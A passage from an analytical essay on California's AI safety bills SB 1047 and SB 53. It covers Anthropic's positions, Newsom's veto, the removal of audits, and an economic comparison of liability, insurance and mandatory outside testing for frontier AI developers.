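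Legislators also strengthened the audits, which Anthropic had not discussed. In the final text, audits begin on 1 January 2026, two years earlier than in the July version. Auditors get access to unredacted material, and the developer has to publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. An auditor who knowingly misrepresents something important can be fined. The Government Operations Agency, an existing state agency, has to write binding rules to ensure the audits' integrity, independence, efficiency and effectiveness, whereas the Frontier Model Division could only have offered guidance. The agency has until the start of 2027 to issue these rules, so the first year's audits might have taken place without them.

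An auditor still could not stop a release, and the developer did not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. But a published report of a serious breach would have given the attorney general evidence for an injunction. The amended bill therefore relied less on fines and more on outside scrutiny and the courts.

### Amodei's letter to the governor

Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom on 21 August, before the final votes. In the letter, Anthropic (2024) placed the amended bill about halfway between the original and the version it had proposed. It now believed that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but it was not certain. News reports fairly described this as cautious support, although Amodei offered the letter to help Newsom decide and did not ask him to sign the bill.

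The benefits Amodei listed were close to the July "safety core". Every covered developer would have to adopt a protocol and be honest about it, whereas some companies still had none and others were vague about theirs. Because the quality of their protocols could affect their liability, developers would have a reason to study the risks and invest in safety research. He also thought companies like Anthropic could manage the burden, and said the high thresholds would largely exempt smaller ones. The amendments had greatly reduced his concerns about innovation.

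Amodei was still worried about the audits. Under the amended bill, the Government Operations Agency would issue non-binding guidance on safety protocols and binding rules for auditors, who would check compliance with the whole bill, including its requirement of reasonable care. He feared that together these provisions might bring back the pre-harm enforcement that legislators had removed elsewhere. For example, the agency could instruct auditors to report any developer that departed from its guidance, which would make the guidance compulsory in practice. His best understanding was that this would not happen, but he found the wording ambiguous. He said that good implementation could produce clear standards and a well-functioning audit system, but poor implementation could distract auditors from the main safety questions.

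Calvin, by contrast, said the same provision made the rules binding to protect the integrity and independence of audits. Developers would choose their own auditors, and he thought that without common rules they might shop for lenient ones. The bill could have separated the two concerns by limiting the agency's rules to auditors' conduct and conflicts of interest, but its reference to the "effectiveness" of audits allowed broader rules.

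Amodei's other main concern was the attorney general's power to enforce the entire bill through injunctions, even before any harm occurred. He called this much narrower than the earlier enforcement powers but still open to overreach. The comparison is right for the bill as a whole, because fines had become much harder to impose, but misleading for injunctions, which the July text had allowed in fewer circumstances. He also repeated the complaints about checks on cloud customers, the 72-hour deadline and whistleblower protections. He thought the state could keep all these burdens manageable by applying the law judiciously.

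The second half of the letter was about regulation in general. Amodei wrote that AI was advancing so fast that some rules were urgent, but that for the same reason nobody had settled on the best ways to reduce the risks. He proposed "very adaptable regulation" and named third-party auditors as one way to achieve it. An auditor can use a better method at the next audit without waiting for a legislature to amend a statute, which may take years. He also suggested laws that set incentives without prescribing behaviour, and laws that require a safety process without dictating its contents.

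The recommendation is consistent with Amodei's worry about the bill's audits only if auditors are largely free to use their own judgment. Who chooses and pays them is therefore important, but he did not discuss either question. He mentioned a more ambitious idea, a system of private regulators with incentives to prevent catastrophes, alongside stronger liability and the regulation of insurance. He wanted some such incentive because, with transparency alone, a company could announce very weak safety practices and face only public disapproval.

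He thought more prescriptive rules might make sense later, "perhaps in as little as 2-3 years", when the industry had established best practices. He noted that such rules often work in mature industries such as aerospace and cars. Elsewhere in the letter he wrote that serious misuse of AI in biology or cyberattacks might be possible in as little as one to three years. By his own estimates, then, the dangers could arrive before anyone was ready to write detailed rules against them, which was a reason to pass an imperfect law in 2024. He also doubted that Congress would act in time, though national security might in theory be a federal matter.

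### The veto

The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate then passed it by 30 to 9. Crouse (2024) dated the Senate vote to 29 August in *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*. Nine senators voted against the bill, up from one in May, even though the amendments had removed several of the provisions companies disliked most.

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and several Democratic members of Congress from California also opposed it. The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development, warned that the shutdown requirement could freeze open-source work, because a developer cannot switch off copies of a model on other people's computers.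 The amended bill addressed at least part of this objection. It did not require developers to be able to shut down copies outside their control, according to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. Earlier that month he had told a technology conference that it could have a "chilling effect on the industry" (ABC News, *California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures*). He gave more space to other reasons in his message to the Senate (Newsom, 2024, *SB 1047 Veto Message*).

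He objected first to a threshold based on cost and computing power. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as large ones or more so, and that a law that ignored them could give the public a false sense of security. The final bill was weak on this point. The state agency could change the computing threshold from 2027, but the $100 million minimum stayed in the statute, so the law would not have covered a cheap model with dangerous abilities. Anthropic saw the high threshold as an advantage, and in July it had asked that the state have authority to raise it so that the law would cover fewer models.

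Newsom also complained that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, regardless of whether the system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. Regulating by use is reasonable for software that approves loans or reads medical scans. It works less well for the harms SB 1047 addressed, because a general-purpose model sold for homework or office work may also be able to explain how to make a pathogen, and a person who wants that information will not disclose their purpose.

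His last reason was that the bill was not based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. He preferred to build on work such as the national security guidance that the federal AI Safety Institute was preparing, though the bill already required the state's guidance and audit rules to be consistent with the institute's guidance. Anthropic had also argued that the science was immature, but it had come to think that the bill would push companies to improve it.

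Newsom did not mention the audits, the injunctions or any other concern that Amodei had singled out. He sounded more willing than Anthropic had in July to support enforcement before harm occurred. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe, and called for safety protocols, "proactive guardrails" and severe, enforceable consequences for bad actors. He also rejected the view that the state should leave the subject to Congress.

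In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, the Office of Senator Scott Wiener called the veto a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations. Newsom asked AI researcher Fei-Fei Li and other experts for a new approach. The working group he convened published its final report in June 2025, and Wiener based SB 53 on its recommendations.

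## Can liability after a disaster replace checks before release?

In its 2024 letters on SB 1047, Anthropic relied on the idea that a developer will prevent a catastrophe more effectively if it expects to pay for the damage than if a state agency tells it what to do. Economists and lawyers have long studied this idea as it applies to road accidents, pollution and nuclear power. Liability works well for many ordinary accidents, but much less well when the harm would far exceed the company's assets.

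### The argument

Put as premises, Anthropic's reasoning in July 2024 was roughly this:

1. Nobody yet knows which measures are best at preventing an AI catastrophe.
2. Developers know more about their own models than regulators do, and they learn faster.
3. Rules that the state writes now may therefore be wrong, and may lock the industry into poor practices for years.
4. A developer that would have to pay for a catastrophe has a reason to use what it knows to prevent one.

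Anthropic's deterrence model depends heavily on the claim about payment. If that claim is false for the largest disasters, a developer might know exactly what to do and still not do it.

### Shavell's four factors

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, examined when a society can rely on lawsuits and when it also needs safety rules. He compared the two on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the party causing the harm could pay for all of it, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. He thought lawsuits were generally enough for typical accidents, but that the state should directly constrain activities with serious hazards to health or the environment.

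The strongest part of Anthropic's case is that developers know more about their models than officials do. A developer can study a model throughout training, while an official may see it late or not at all. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, assumed that a regulator cannot tell how much harm each company might do and must therefore set one standard for all of them, based on the average. The safer companies then spend too much on precautions and the more dangerous ones too little. Under liability, each company can match its precautions to its own risk.

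This advantage is smaller for frontier AI than for most industries. Frontier developers are few enough for a regulator to examine each one separately, and they lack governments' classified knowledge about weapons. Shavell also considered a case in which the regulator knows something about a danger that companies don't. Companies that underestimate the risk take too little care, and regulation can correct this. Anthropic's plan let sceptics ignore risks they did not believe in, but in Shavell's model, the chance that they are wrong is a reason to regulate.

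The lack of established practices would also make it hard for courts to judge whether a developer had followed them. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) distinguished strict liability, under which a company pays for any harm it causes, from negligence, under which it pays only if it took less care than it should have. Anthropic's plan was closer to negligence, because a developer would share liability only if its protocol fell short of best practices or relevant standards. A court would judge the protocol with hindsight, but the developer has to choose its safeguards beforehand. Shavell noted that fear of a mistaken verdict can lead companies to take the wrong amount of care, sometimes too much. Strict liability would avoid this difficulty, but Anthropic did not propose it.

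### A developer that cannot pay

Economists call a company judgment-proof if it could not pay in full for the harm it might cause. For example, suppose the developer of the fictional model Heron is worth $20 billion, and an attacker who got past Heron's filter could do $200 billion of harm. The chance of such an attack is 1 in 1,000 each year, and a better filter costing $50 million a year would cut it to 1 in 2,000.

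| Yearly figures | For society | For the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the attack happens | $200 billion | $20 billion |
| Expected loss with the old filter | $200 million | $20 million |
| Expected loss with the better filter | $100 million | $10 million |
| Saving in expected loss | $100 million | $10 million |
| Cost of the better filter | $50 million | $50 million |
| Net result of buying it | Gain of $50 million | Loss of $40 million |

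Society would gain from the better filter, but a developer that cared only about money would refuse to buy it. Bankruptcy would limit its loss to $20 billion, so it would have no financial reason to prevent the other $180 billion of harm. It would spend at most $10 million a year on the filter, which costs $50 million. Liability would make the purchase worthwhile only if the developer had at least $100 billion to lose.

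Shavell put the same reasoning in a formula. Let x be spending on care, p(x) the chance of an accident at that level of spending, and h the harm. Society does best when x + p(x) × h is as low as possible. A company with assets y that faces a chance q of being sued will instead minimise x + p(x) × q × min(h, y), where min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. The company takes the right amount of care only if it is certain to be sued and can pay for all the harm.

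AI developers vary widely in how much they could pay. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Cristian Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, assessed whether they could survive a $20 billion bill, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. Trout found that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon almost certainly could. Smaller companies such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not, while Anthropic and OpenAI might be able to raise the money from investors. Trout used finances from the first half of 2025, and the leading companies have grown since.

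Trout had argued earlier that inability to pay was the industry's main problem, and was surprised to find that it probably wasn't. But insurers can pay only up to $20 billion, and a disaster could cost far more. A severe engineered pandemic might cost more than even the richest technology company could pay. A developer's market value would probably also collapse after such a disaster, and Trout noted that the assets of younger AI companies are mostly intangible or depend on staff who can leave.

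Trout put more weight on the race for customers. Preventing a rare catastrophe does little to win business, and a startup may fear falling behind more than being sued. Trout doubted that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash to cover a major accident. Trout was guessing about two people, but also cited press reports that leading companies had rushed tests for dangerous capabilities or run them only after release.

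The formula also leaves out motives that might make a developer more careful. Managers may care about the victims, or about future profits that bankruptcy would destroy. Anthropic might well buy Heron's better filter for these reasons, but a law also has to work for companies that don't have them.

### Lawsuits and their costs

Victims may also fail to sue. Shavell observed that harm to health and the environment often goes unpunished because it is spread among many people or hard to trace. After a biological attack, investigators might never learn which model the attacker had used. An attacker could combine answers from several models with information from textbooks, or run a downloaded model that leaves no record with its developer. Even if investigators identified the model, victims suing under Anthropic's plan would have to prove that a defect in the protocol had materially contributed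 to the attack. If Heron's developer had only an even chance of facing a successful suit, it would spend at most $5 million a year on the filter, down from $10 million.

The usual remedy for a low chance of a lawsuit is to increase the damages, in this case by doubling them. But larger damages do not deter a company that could not pay the smaller sum. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has suggested imposing punitive damages for smaller accidents related to uninsurable ones. If a failed attack with Heron's help injured ten people, for example, a court might make the developer pay damages for the much worse attack it had risked. Trout objected in an earlier paper, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), that suitable smaller accidents might be hard to find and that punishing them would send developers an indirect and noisy signal. A smaller accident also might not happen before the uninsurable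 one.

Liability costs less to run than a testing regime, because testing costs money for every model covered, while courts act only after harm has occurred. Lawsuits are expensive, though, and Shavell cited estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim. For frontier models, avoiding regulation also saves little compared with the large harm that could result, because there are so few developers to test.

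These points support liability for harms that a developer could pay for and that victims could trace to it, and regulation for larger or less traceable disasters. The two can also be used together. In Shavell's model, a regulator should usually set a lower standard when companies also face liability, because fear of lawsuits will make many of the more dangerous companies exceed it. If companies have too little to lose or are too unlikely to be sued, liability adds nothing, and the regulator should set the same standard it would without liability. Heron's developer may be close to that case, because it could pay only a tenth of the harm.

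### Should the law wait for harm?

Critics of Anthropic's letters questioned how a company that expected serious misuse to become possible within one to three years could oppose enforcement before harm. The threat of liability does influence developers before harm occurs, but on Anthropic's timetable they would have little time to learn from lawsuits. Anthropic expected best practices to emerge over time, and a court's first verdict on a developer's safeguards might come years after the first catastrophe.

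One could reply that Anthropic's prediction of when dangerous capabilities would appear has no bearing on whether a new California agency was the right body to control them, and that federal security agencies might do it better. But Amodei had accepted in the August letter that Congress would probably not act in time.

Anthropic's better reply was that a mistaken early rule also reduces safety. It compared safety protocols to wet clay and feared that the law would set them too early. The Heron figures give a rough idea of how reliable a regulator would have to be. Suppose the state orders the developer to spend $50 million a year on a particular filter. The right filter saves society $100 million and the wrong one saves nothing, so the order is worthwhile only if the regulator is more likely than not to choose correctly. If the wrong filter also diverted staff from more useful work and raised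 the risk by a quarter, the regulator would need to be right at least two times in three.

In 2024 it was reasonable to doubt that a new agency could meet that standard for particular safeguards. This is a much weaker objection to compulsory testing, because a state that requires an outside test does not have to know which safeguard is best and can change the tests as methods improve. A poor test does not force a developer to adopt a poor safeguard, though it still wastes money and can give false reassurance.

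### What an outside test adds to liability

Outside testing would make liability work better by recording what a developer knew before release. An outside report would be better evidence of reasonable care than the developer's own protocol, because its author did not build the model. If virologists had warned Heron's developer that the model's filter was weak, the developer could hardly claim in court that nobody had foreseen the danger. Their approval of the filter would strengthen the developer's claim to have taken reasonable care.

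In the Heron example, such a warning could at most raise the chance of a successful suit from 50% to 100%. The developer would then be willing to spend $10 million a year on the better filter instead of $5 million, still only a fifth of its price. Better evidence would not make the developer able to pay the full damages.

Liability may make developers less willing to test, because a company that can choose whether to hire a tester can avoid creating a document that victims might use against it. Courts could discourage this by treating a failure to get an outside test as evidence of carelessness, or the law could make testing compulsory. However, a developer that was tested might be able to defend itself with a favourable report from a tester who had missed the problem.

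Liability also doesn't give the tester any power to stop a release. If the experts call Heron's filter inadequate and the company releases the model anyway, they can only publish their opinion. Stopping the release would require a separate legal power, such as a regulator's order or a court's injunction. A test would be more useful to a regulator with that power, because it shows how dangerous the individual AI model is. In Shavell's model, regulation was clumsy because the regulator lacked that information.

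### Licensed private regulators

Amodei's August letter had named private regulators and insurance as middle options. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, had already developed the idea of private regulation with the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). *Regulatory Markets* (2023), also by Hadfield and Clark, set out a fuller version, which a law journal published in 2026.

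Under their plan, the government sets the result it wants and licenses private companies or nonprofits that can show their methods achieve it. Each AI developer must hire one of these private regulators, which can impose requirements and collect fines with the government's authority. Developers can switch between regulators, which compete on cost and efficiency. A regulator that fails to achieve the government's goal can lose its licence, which is meant to keep regulators from competing by being lenient.

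Hadfield and Clark used biological weapons as an example. The government would set a date by which every frontier developer, including those that publish their models' weights, would need a contract with a licensed red-teaming company. A panel of experts would license companies whose work justified high confidence that a model did not help non-state attackers produce certain toxins. The panel would decide what counted as high confidence and revise its requirements as it learned more. This flexibility addresses Anthropic's objection to static rules.

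However, this plan involves a great deal of enforcement before any harm occurs. If a licensed company could make its approval a condition of release, Heron's developer would face a stricter check than the one Anthropic had opposed in July, though it would come from a private body.

Hadfield and Clark acknowledged that competition among private regulators might fail if only two or three companies develop a particular kind of AI, because each regulator needs several customers and must be able to lose some. They also warned that private regulators might help their customers cheat, so the government would have to monitor results and be ready to withdraw licences. Monitoring results is easier for self-driving cars, where officials can count crashes, than for biological attacks, where years without an attack may mean only that nobody has tried. To guard against biological attacks, officials would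 have to judge the quality of the red teaming, which takes expertise that Anthropic thought new state agencies lacked.

### Insurance as regulation

An insurer that will have to pay for a disaster has a reason to prevent it. It can inspect the customer, charge more for dangerous practices and refuse cover to companies that do not meet its standards. American Nuclear Insurers, for example, employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants regularly and uses the results to set its prices. But insurance can also make customers careless because someone else will pay, which economists call moral hazard. Trout argued that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts outweigh this effect.

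In theory, insurance could solve Heron's problem completely. If the developer had to insure against the full $200 billion, and the insurer could see which filter it used, a fair premium would be $200 million a year with the old filter and $100 million with the better one. The developer would then spend $50 million on the better filter to save $100 million in premiums. The law would have to require the developer to buy this policy, because it can lose only $20 billion without it.

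No insurer would sell such a policy. Existing policies almost always exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure, and Trout expected ordinary insurers to refuse AI catastrophe cover much above $500 million. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, writing in 2025 about lessons from cybersecurity, were also sceptical of relying on liability and insurance to make AI safe. Trout cited them on the risk that insurers' exclusions would leave a catastrophe policy worth little.

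Trout therefore proposed a narrow mandate. A few frontier developers would have to carry perhaps $2 billion or more of cover for specified catastrophes, with no exclusions for the worst risks. A developer could not use an insurer that it alone owned and that covered only itself. The government would encourage the developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and threaten to make the insurance industry provide the cover if they did not. A mutual could pay for safety research that no single company would fund because its rivals would benefit too.

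Insurance prices alone would change little. If $2 billion of insurance were added to the $20 billion that Heron's developer could lose, the better filter's annual saving to the developer and insurer together would rise from $10 million to $11 million. Trout's proposal depends much more on inspections, shared research and minimum standards. These might work on a developer that was overconfident or preoccupied with its rivals, which Trout considered the larger problem. They would be less likely to persuade a developer that had calculated the savings correctly and decided not to pay for the filter.

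In a negligence case, courts tend to compare a company with the rest of its industry, so a single insurer covering every developer might save money by keeping the industry's standards low. Trout therefore preferred strict liability. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), another of Trout's papers, uses nuclear power as its model. Developers alone would be strictly liable for AI catastrophes, up to a cap set well above what they could otherwise pay, and would have to carry insurance.

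For disasters too large for any insurer, Trout has suggested that the government act as insurer of last resort and charge developers according to their risk. This would work much like a tax based on expected harm, which, as Shavell pointed out, can influence a company that could never pay for the harm itself. A fee of $200 million a year, falling to $100 million with the better filter, would persuade Heron's developer to buy the filter. But someone would have to estimate the chance of an attack, and how much the filter reduced it, without any past disasters to go by. The government could not safely take the developer's word, so it would need outsiders to examine the model and its safeguards before any harm occurred.

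## Why did Anthropic endorse SB 53, which does not require outside testing?

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, even though the bill did not make testing mandatory and Amodei had said less than a year earlier that testing absolutely had to be. Anthropic gave three main reasons: the bill would write into law what Anthropic and several rivals already did, it relied on disclosure instead of technical rules, and AI was advancing too fast to wait for Congress.

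### The working group's "trust but verify" report

The expert group that Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047 published a draft report in March 2025 and the final version in June. The group took a "trust but verify" approach, under which developers should disclose how they assess and limit risks, because they know the most about their models. It drew a comparison with the tobacco industry, which had concealed its knowledge that smoking causes lung cancer.

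The group also wanted outsiders to check what developers disclosed. In a passage that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted in July, it argued that transparency was not enough, because developers do not fully understand the technology and can disclose only what they know. Outside evaluators could add more people, a wider range of backgrounds, and independence from the developer. The group defined independence strictly, classing contractors as "second-party" evaluators, so a firm that a developer hires to test its model would not count as a third party.

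People who commented on the draft pointed out that there were few experienced evaluators and no agreed standards, and that evaluators had trouble getting access to the models.

In its response to the draft, Anthropic praised transparency as a "low-cost, high-impact" way to build evidence about a new technology. It noted that no law required a frontier company to have a safety policy, publish one or document its tests, and said governments could fix this in a light-touch way. It mentioned that it supplemented its own testing with third-party testing, but did not ask California to require third-party testing.

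On 7 July Anthropic published a proposal for a federal transparency law. It would require the largest developers to publish a safety framework and, whenever they released a model, a system card summarising their tests. It would prohibit them from lying about their compliance with the framework and from punishing employees who reported violations. The standards would be flexible, and smaller developers would be exempt. When Anthropic summarised the proposal's core tenets later that year, none involved an outside evaluator. A developer's own employees would have been the people best placed to expose a false statement.

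### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 dealt mainly with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster until 8 July 2025, when Wiener added transparency rules. According to Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, the rules codified voluntary commitments that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

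SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the developer decides whether a model is dangerous, chooses safeguards, protects the model's weights, responds to incidents and manages risks from models it uses internally. The law sets no standard for any of these. The developer must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

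The developer must publish a report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results before or when it releases a new frontier model. The report can be part of the system card. The developer may redact trade secrets and information that could endanger security, but must explain the redactions as far as it safely can.

The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months. These summaries are confidential, whereas the bill's July text would have made developers publish their assessments of these risks.

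Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition of an incident became much narrower while the bill was in the Assembly. In July it included any theft of a model's weights, but in the final law a theft counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer whose most dangerous model is stolen therefore does not have to report the theft under this provision until someone is hurt.

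The law's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose jobs involve assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It protects them when they report violations of the law or warn of a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation. One maximum fine is 0.2% of $500 million, the annual revenue at which a developer counts as large.

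### What it requires about outside evaluators

Two of these duties mention outside evaluators. The safety framework must describe the developer's approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and how well its safeguards work. The report at release must summarise, in the law firm Mayer Brown's (2025) wording, "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A developer that used no outside evaluators can say so and still comply.

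The July text would have required much more detail. Developers would have had to disclose when outside evaluators got access before release, how much access they had, whether they were independent, and whether the developer had restricted their work or what they could tell the public and officials. Readers need these details to judge an outside test, because without them three weeks of expert work on an unfiltered model can look much the same in a summary as an afternoon with the public version.

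Suppose the virologists who tested the fictional model Heron conclude that its filter is too weak. If their work was part of the assessment in the developer's framework, the developer must summarise the result. It writes the summary itself, but must not make materially false or misleading statements about the risk. It can still release Heron unless its framework rules that out.

The virologists would also take a risk if they went to the authorities. The July text banned contracts that stopped outside firms from telling the attorney general about a catastrophic risk. Legislators later removed contractors from the whistleblower rules, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in September that this left outside red-teamers and auditors unprotected.

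SB 53 can still make a voluntary promise binding. If a developer's framework commits it to outside testing before every major release, skipping the test breaks the law. The developer can drop the commitment by changing its framework, but it has to publish the change and the reasons for it.

### The audit requirement that legislators removed

For a few weeks in the summer of 2025, SB 53 included a requirement for independent audits. Wiener agreed to add it on 16 July at the request of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which compared letting developers check themselves to letting students grade their own exams. From 2030, each large developer would have had to hire an independent auditor every year and give it all the material it reasonably needed. The auditor would have reported any substantial failure to follow the safety protocol, and any part of the protocol too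 vague to check. The committee chose 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow.

This was a modest requirement, since the auditor would not have tested models or judged whether the protocol was good enough to prevent a catastrophe. The attorney general would have received only a high-level summary, exempt from public records law. The attorney general would also have published anonymised findings about the industry as a whole, so the public might have learned that a developer had broken its own rules, but not which developer.

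Legislators dropped the audits about six weeks later. Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025) still listed the audit section on 26 August. According to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), an Assembly committee approved further amendments on 29 August, and the amended text followed on 2 September. The official summaries in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) indicate that this was the first version without the audits. The news site Transformer confirmed the timing that week in *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, and commented that enforcement was now more "trust" than "verify".

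It is unclear who asked for the audit requirement to be removed. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", but did not say whose concerns led to this change. The opponents' letters it quoted offer little evidence, because the July letters responded to a version from before the audit requirement was added, and the September letter to one from after it was removed.

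San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* describes an attempt to find out who was behind the late amendments. Wiener said he could not recall the details, and his office declined to name the people and organisations involved. His staff confirmed that he had talked with TechNet, a trade group that represents AI companies, and that Anthropic had given "technical assistance". The Senate Rules Committee released letters to other committees, but no direct communications with Wiener or his staff.

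The broadcaster KQED linked to a Politico story about the September amendments, and the link mentions "apparent input from OpenAI, others" but not the audits. None of this shows that Anthropic asked legislators to remove the audits. The company had an opportunity to comment, as TechNet did, but nobody has published what it said. Anthropic endorsed the bill six days after the text without audits appeared, but it could have done so whether it opposed the audits, wanted them or had no strong view.

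### The endorsement

KQED described Anthropic as the first large AI company to back the bill. In its announcement, Anthropic argued that without a law, competition might tempt companies to cut back their safety programmes and disclose less about them. SB 53 would make all these companies meet the same requirements. Anthropic could support this without changing much, because it already published a safety framework and system cards.

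Anthropic contrasted SB 53's disclosure rules with the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". Amodei told KQED that complying with "all these precise tests" under SB 1047 would have been too rigid. But SB 1047 let developers choose their own tests. Its main requirements, none of which are in SB 53, were that developers take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk, and have an auditor check their compliance every year.

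Anthropic also said that SB 53 implemented the working group's "trust but verify" approach through disclosure. That description makes the bill sound closer to the working group's approach than it was. The working group had called outside assessment essential because disclosure by developers was not enough, and legislators had just removed the only outside check that the bill required. Disclosure has limits even according to the law's own findings. In the text in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the findings state that safety will also depend on developers "taking due care", which the law does not require.

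The announcement ended with three requests for later laws:

1. A better way to decide which models to regulate, because a threshold based on computing power might miss some powerful ones.
2. More detail from developers about their tests and safeguards.
3. Power for regulators to update the rules as the technology changes.

Legislators had just weakened the bill on the second and third points. The July text required developers to describe their protocols "in specific detail" and let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer. The final law requires less detail and lets the state's Department of Technology only recommend new definitions to the Legislature. So Anthropic was willing to ask for provisions the bill had recently lost, including more regulatory power, which it had distrusted in 2024. But it did not ask legislators to restore the audits or to require outside testing.

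### How much of Anthropic's 2024 alternative became law?

SB 53 is much closer to the law Anthropic described in its July 2024 letter than SB 1047 ever was.

| Anthropic's request in July 2024 | SB 53 | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Companies publish a safety protocol and decide its contents | They publish a framework covering listed topics, with no set standard | Yes |
| Before harm, the state acts only on missing or ignored protocols, false statements and imminent catastrophic risk | Fines for breaking disclosure rules or the developer's own framework, but no special power over imminent risk | Mostly |
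| A developer shares liability if a weak protocol contributes to a catastrophe | No liability clause | No |
| Courts consider the quality of the protocol when judging reasonable care | No such clause | No |
| No new regulator | Existing state offices do the work | Yes |
| 15 days to report incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Mostly |
| Publication of a redacted protocol | Publication with redactions | Yes |
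| No pricing rules or checks on cloud customers | Neither | Yes |
| Less emphasis on tests that outsiders can repeat | No duty to make tests repeatable | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection only for reports of false statements and protocol breaches | Protection also covers warnings of catastrophic danger | No |
| No contractors in the whistleblower rules | Only employees in certain safety roles | Yes |
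| No catch-all category of harm, and an exemption for authorised military and intelligence work | A fixed list of harms, and an exemption for lawful federal activity | Yes |

The similarities do not prove that Anthropic caused them. Other companies had opposed the same parts of SB 1047, and Wiener needed a bill that Newsom would sign.

The most important omission from SB 53 is the liability clause. The bill gives developers the freedom they would have had under Anthropic's deterrence model without the liability that was meant to justify it. According to Transformer, the working group's report had no serious discussion of liability. Anthropic did not include it in its three requests either.

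Under SB 53, a company can therefore announce very weak safety practices and suffer only public disapproval, as Amodei had warned Newsom in 2024. Heron's developer can legally use the weak filter if its published plan accepts that filter. If the plan promises the better filter and the developer does not install it, the maximum fine for that violation is $1 million, while the filter costs $50 million a year.

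Victims of a disaster could still sue under ordinary negligence law, and SB 53 might help them. Transformer pointed out that published safety policies could show a court what counts as reasonable care in the industry. A developer whose framework was much weaker than its rivals' would then struggle to defend it. This keeps a little of the deterrence Anthropic had wanted.

### A retreat, or the strongest law that could pass?

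One could read the endorsement as a retreat. In November 2024, Amodei wanted mandatory testing within about a year. Nearly a year later, Anthropic praised a bill that did not require outside testing and described its disclosure rules as a way to "trust but verify". Anthropic's request for a federal law was no stronger on outside testing.

Anthropic may instead have supported SB 53 because it was the strongest law that could pass. Newsom had vetoed the previous bill, SB 1047, and large trade groups still opposed SB 53 or wanted changes even after legislators had weakened it. In August OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser who had criticised SB 1047, told Transformer that he was only about 75% confident that SB 53 would become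 law that September. Amodei told KQED that the bill could go further.

The committee that added audits to the bill approved it without opposition, but neither full chamber voted on that version, so the votes don't show whether a bill with audits could have passed. The audit requirement would not have taken effect for more than four years, so legislators were unlikely to remove it unless someone with influence objected. A requirement to test models before release would probably have met much stronger opposition.

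This is a good reason to endorse SB 53, since a law that makes companies publish their safety plans and follow them is better than no law. But it does not explain why Anthropic left outside testing off its list of requests for later laws. Asking for it there would not have endangered the bill, and the list included other things that legislators had refused. The reason also does not explain why Anthropic's federal proposal left out outside testing, since the proposal could have required it after a delay, as California's bill did with audits.

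Anthropic may have thought that evaluators were still too few and too inexperienced for a mandate. That would fit its view in 2024 that practice runs should come first, and disclosure could help by showing which companies already used outside evaluators. In that case, details about evaluators' access and independence would have been especially useful, but Anthropic asked only for more detail about tests and safeguards in general. The endorsement is easy to defend as a compromise, but Anthropic's own proposals in 2025 were weaker on outside testing than its proposals in 2023 and 2024.

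### Compliance since January 2026

Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework. It covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and the risks that a model sabotages work or escapes human control. It also sets out tiers for judging how dangerous a model is and explains how the company protects its models' weights and responds to incidents.

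Anthropic kept its framework for complying with SB 53 and other regulations separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which remains voluntary and describes what the company considers best practice, even where that goes beyond the law. This lets Anthropic set ambitious goals without risking a fine for missing them, but a promise of outside review in the RSP may not be legally binding unless the compliance framework repeats it. SB 53's ban on misleading statements still applies, so Anthropic could not falsely claim to have kept such a promise if the claim was material to how it managed catastrophic risk.

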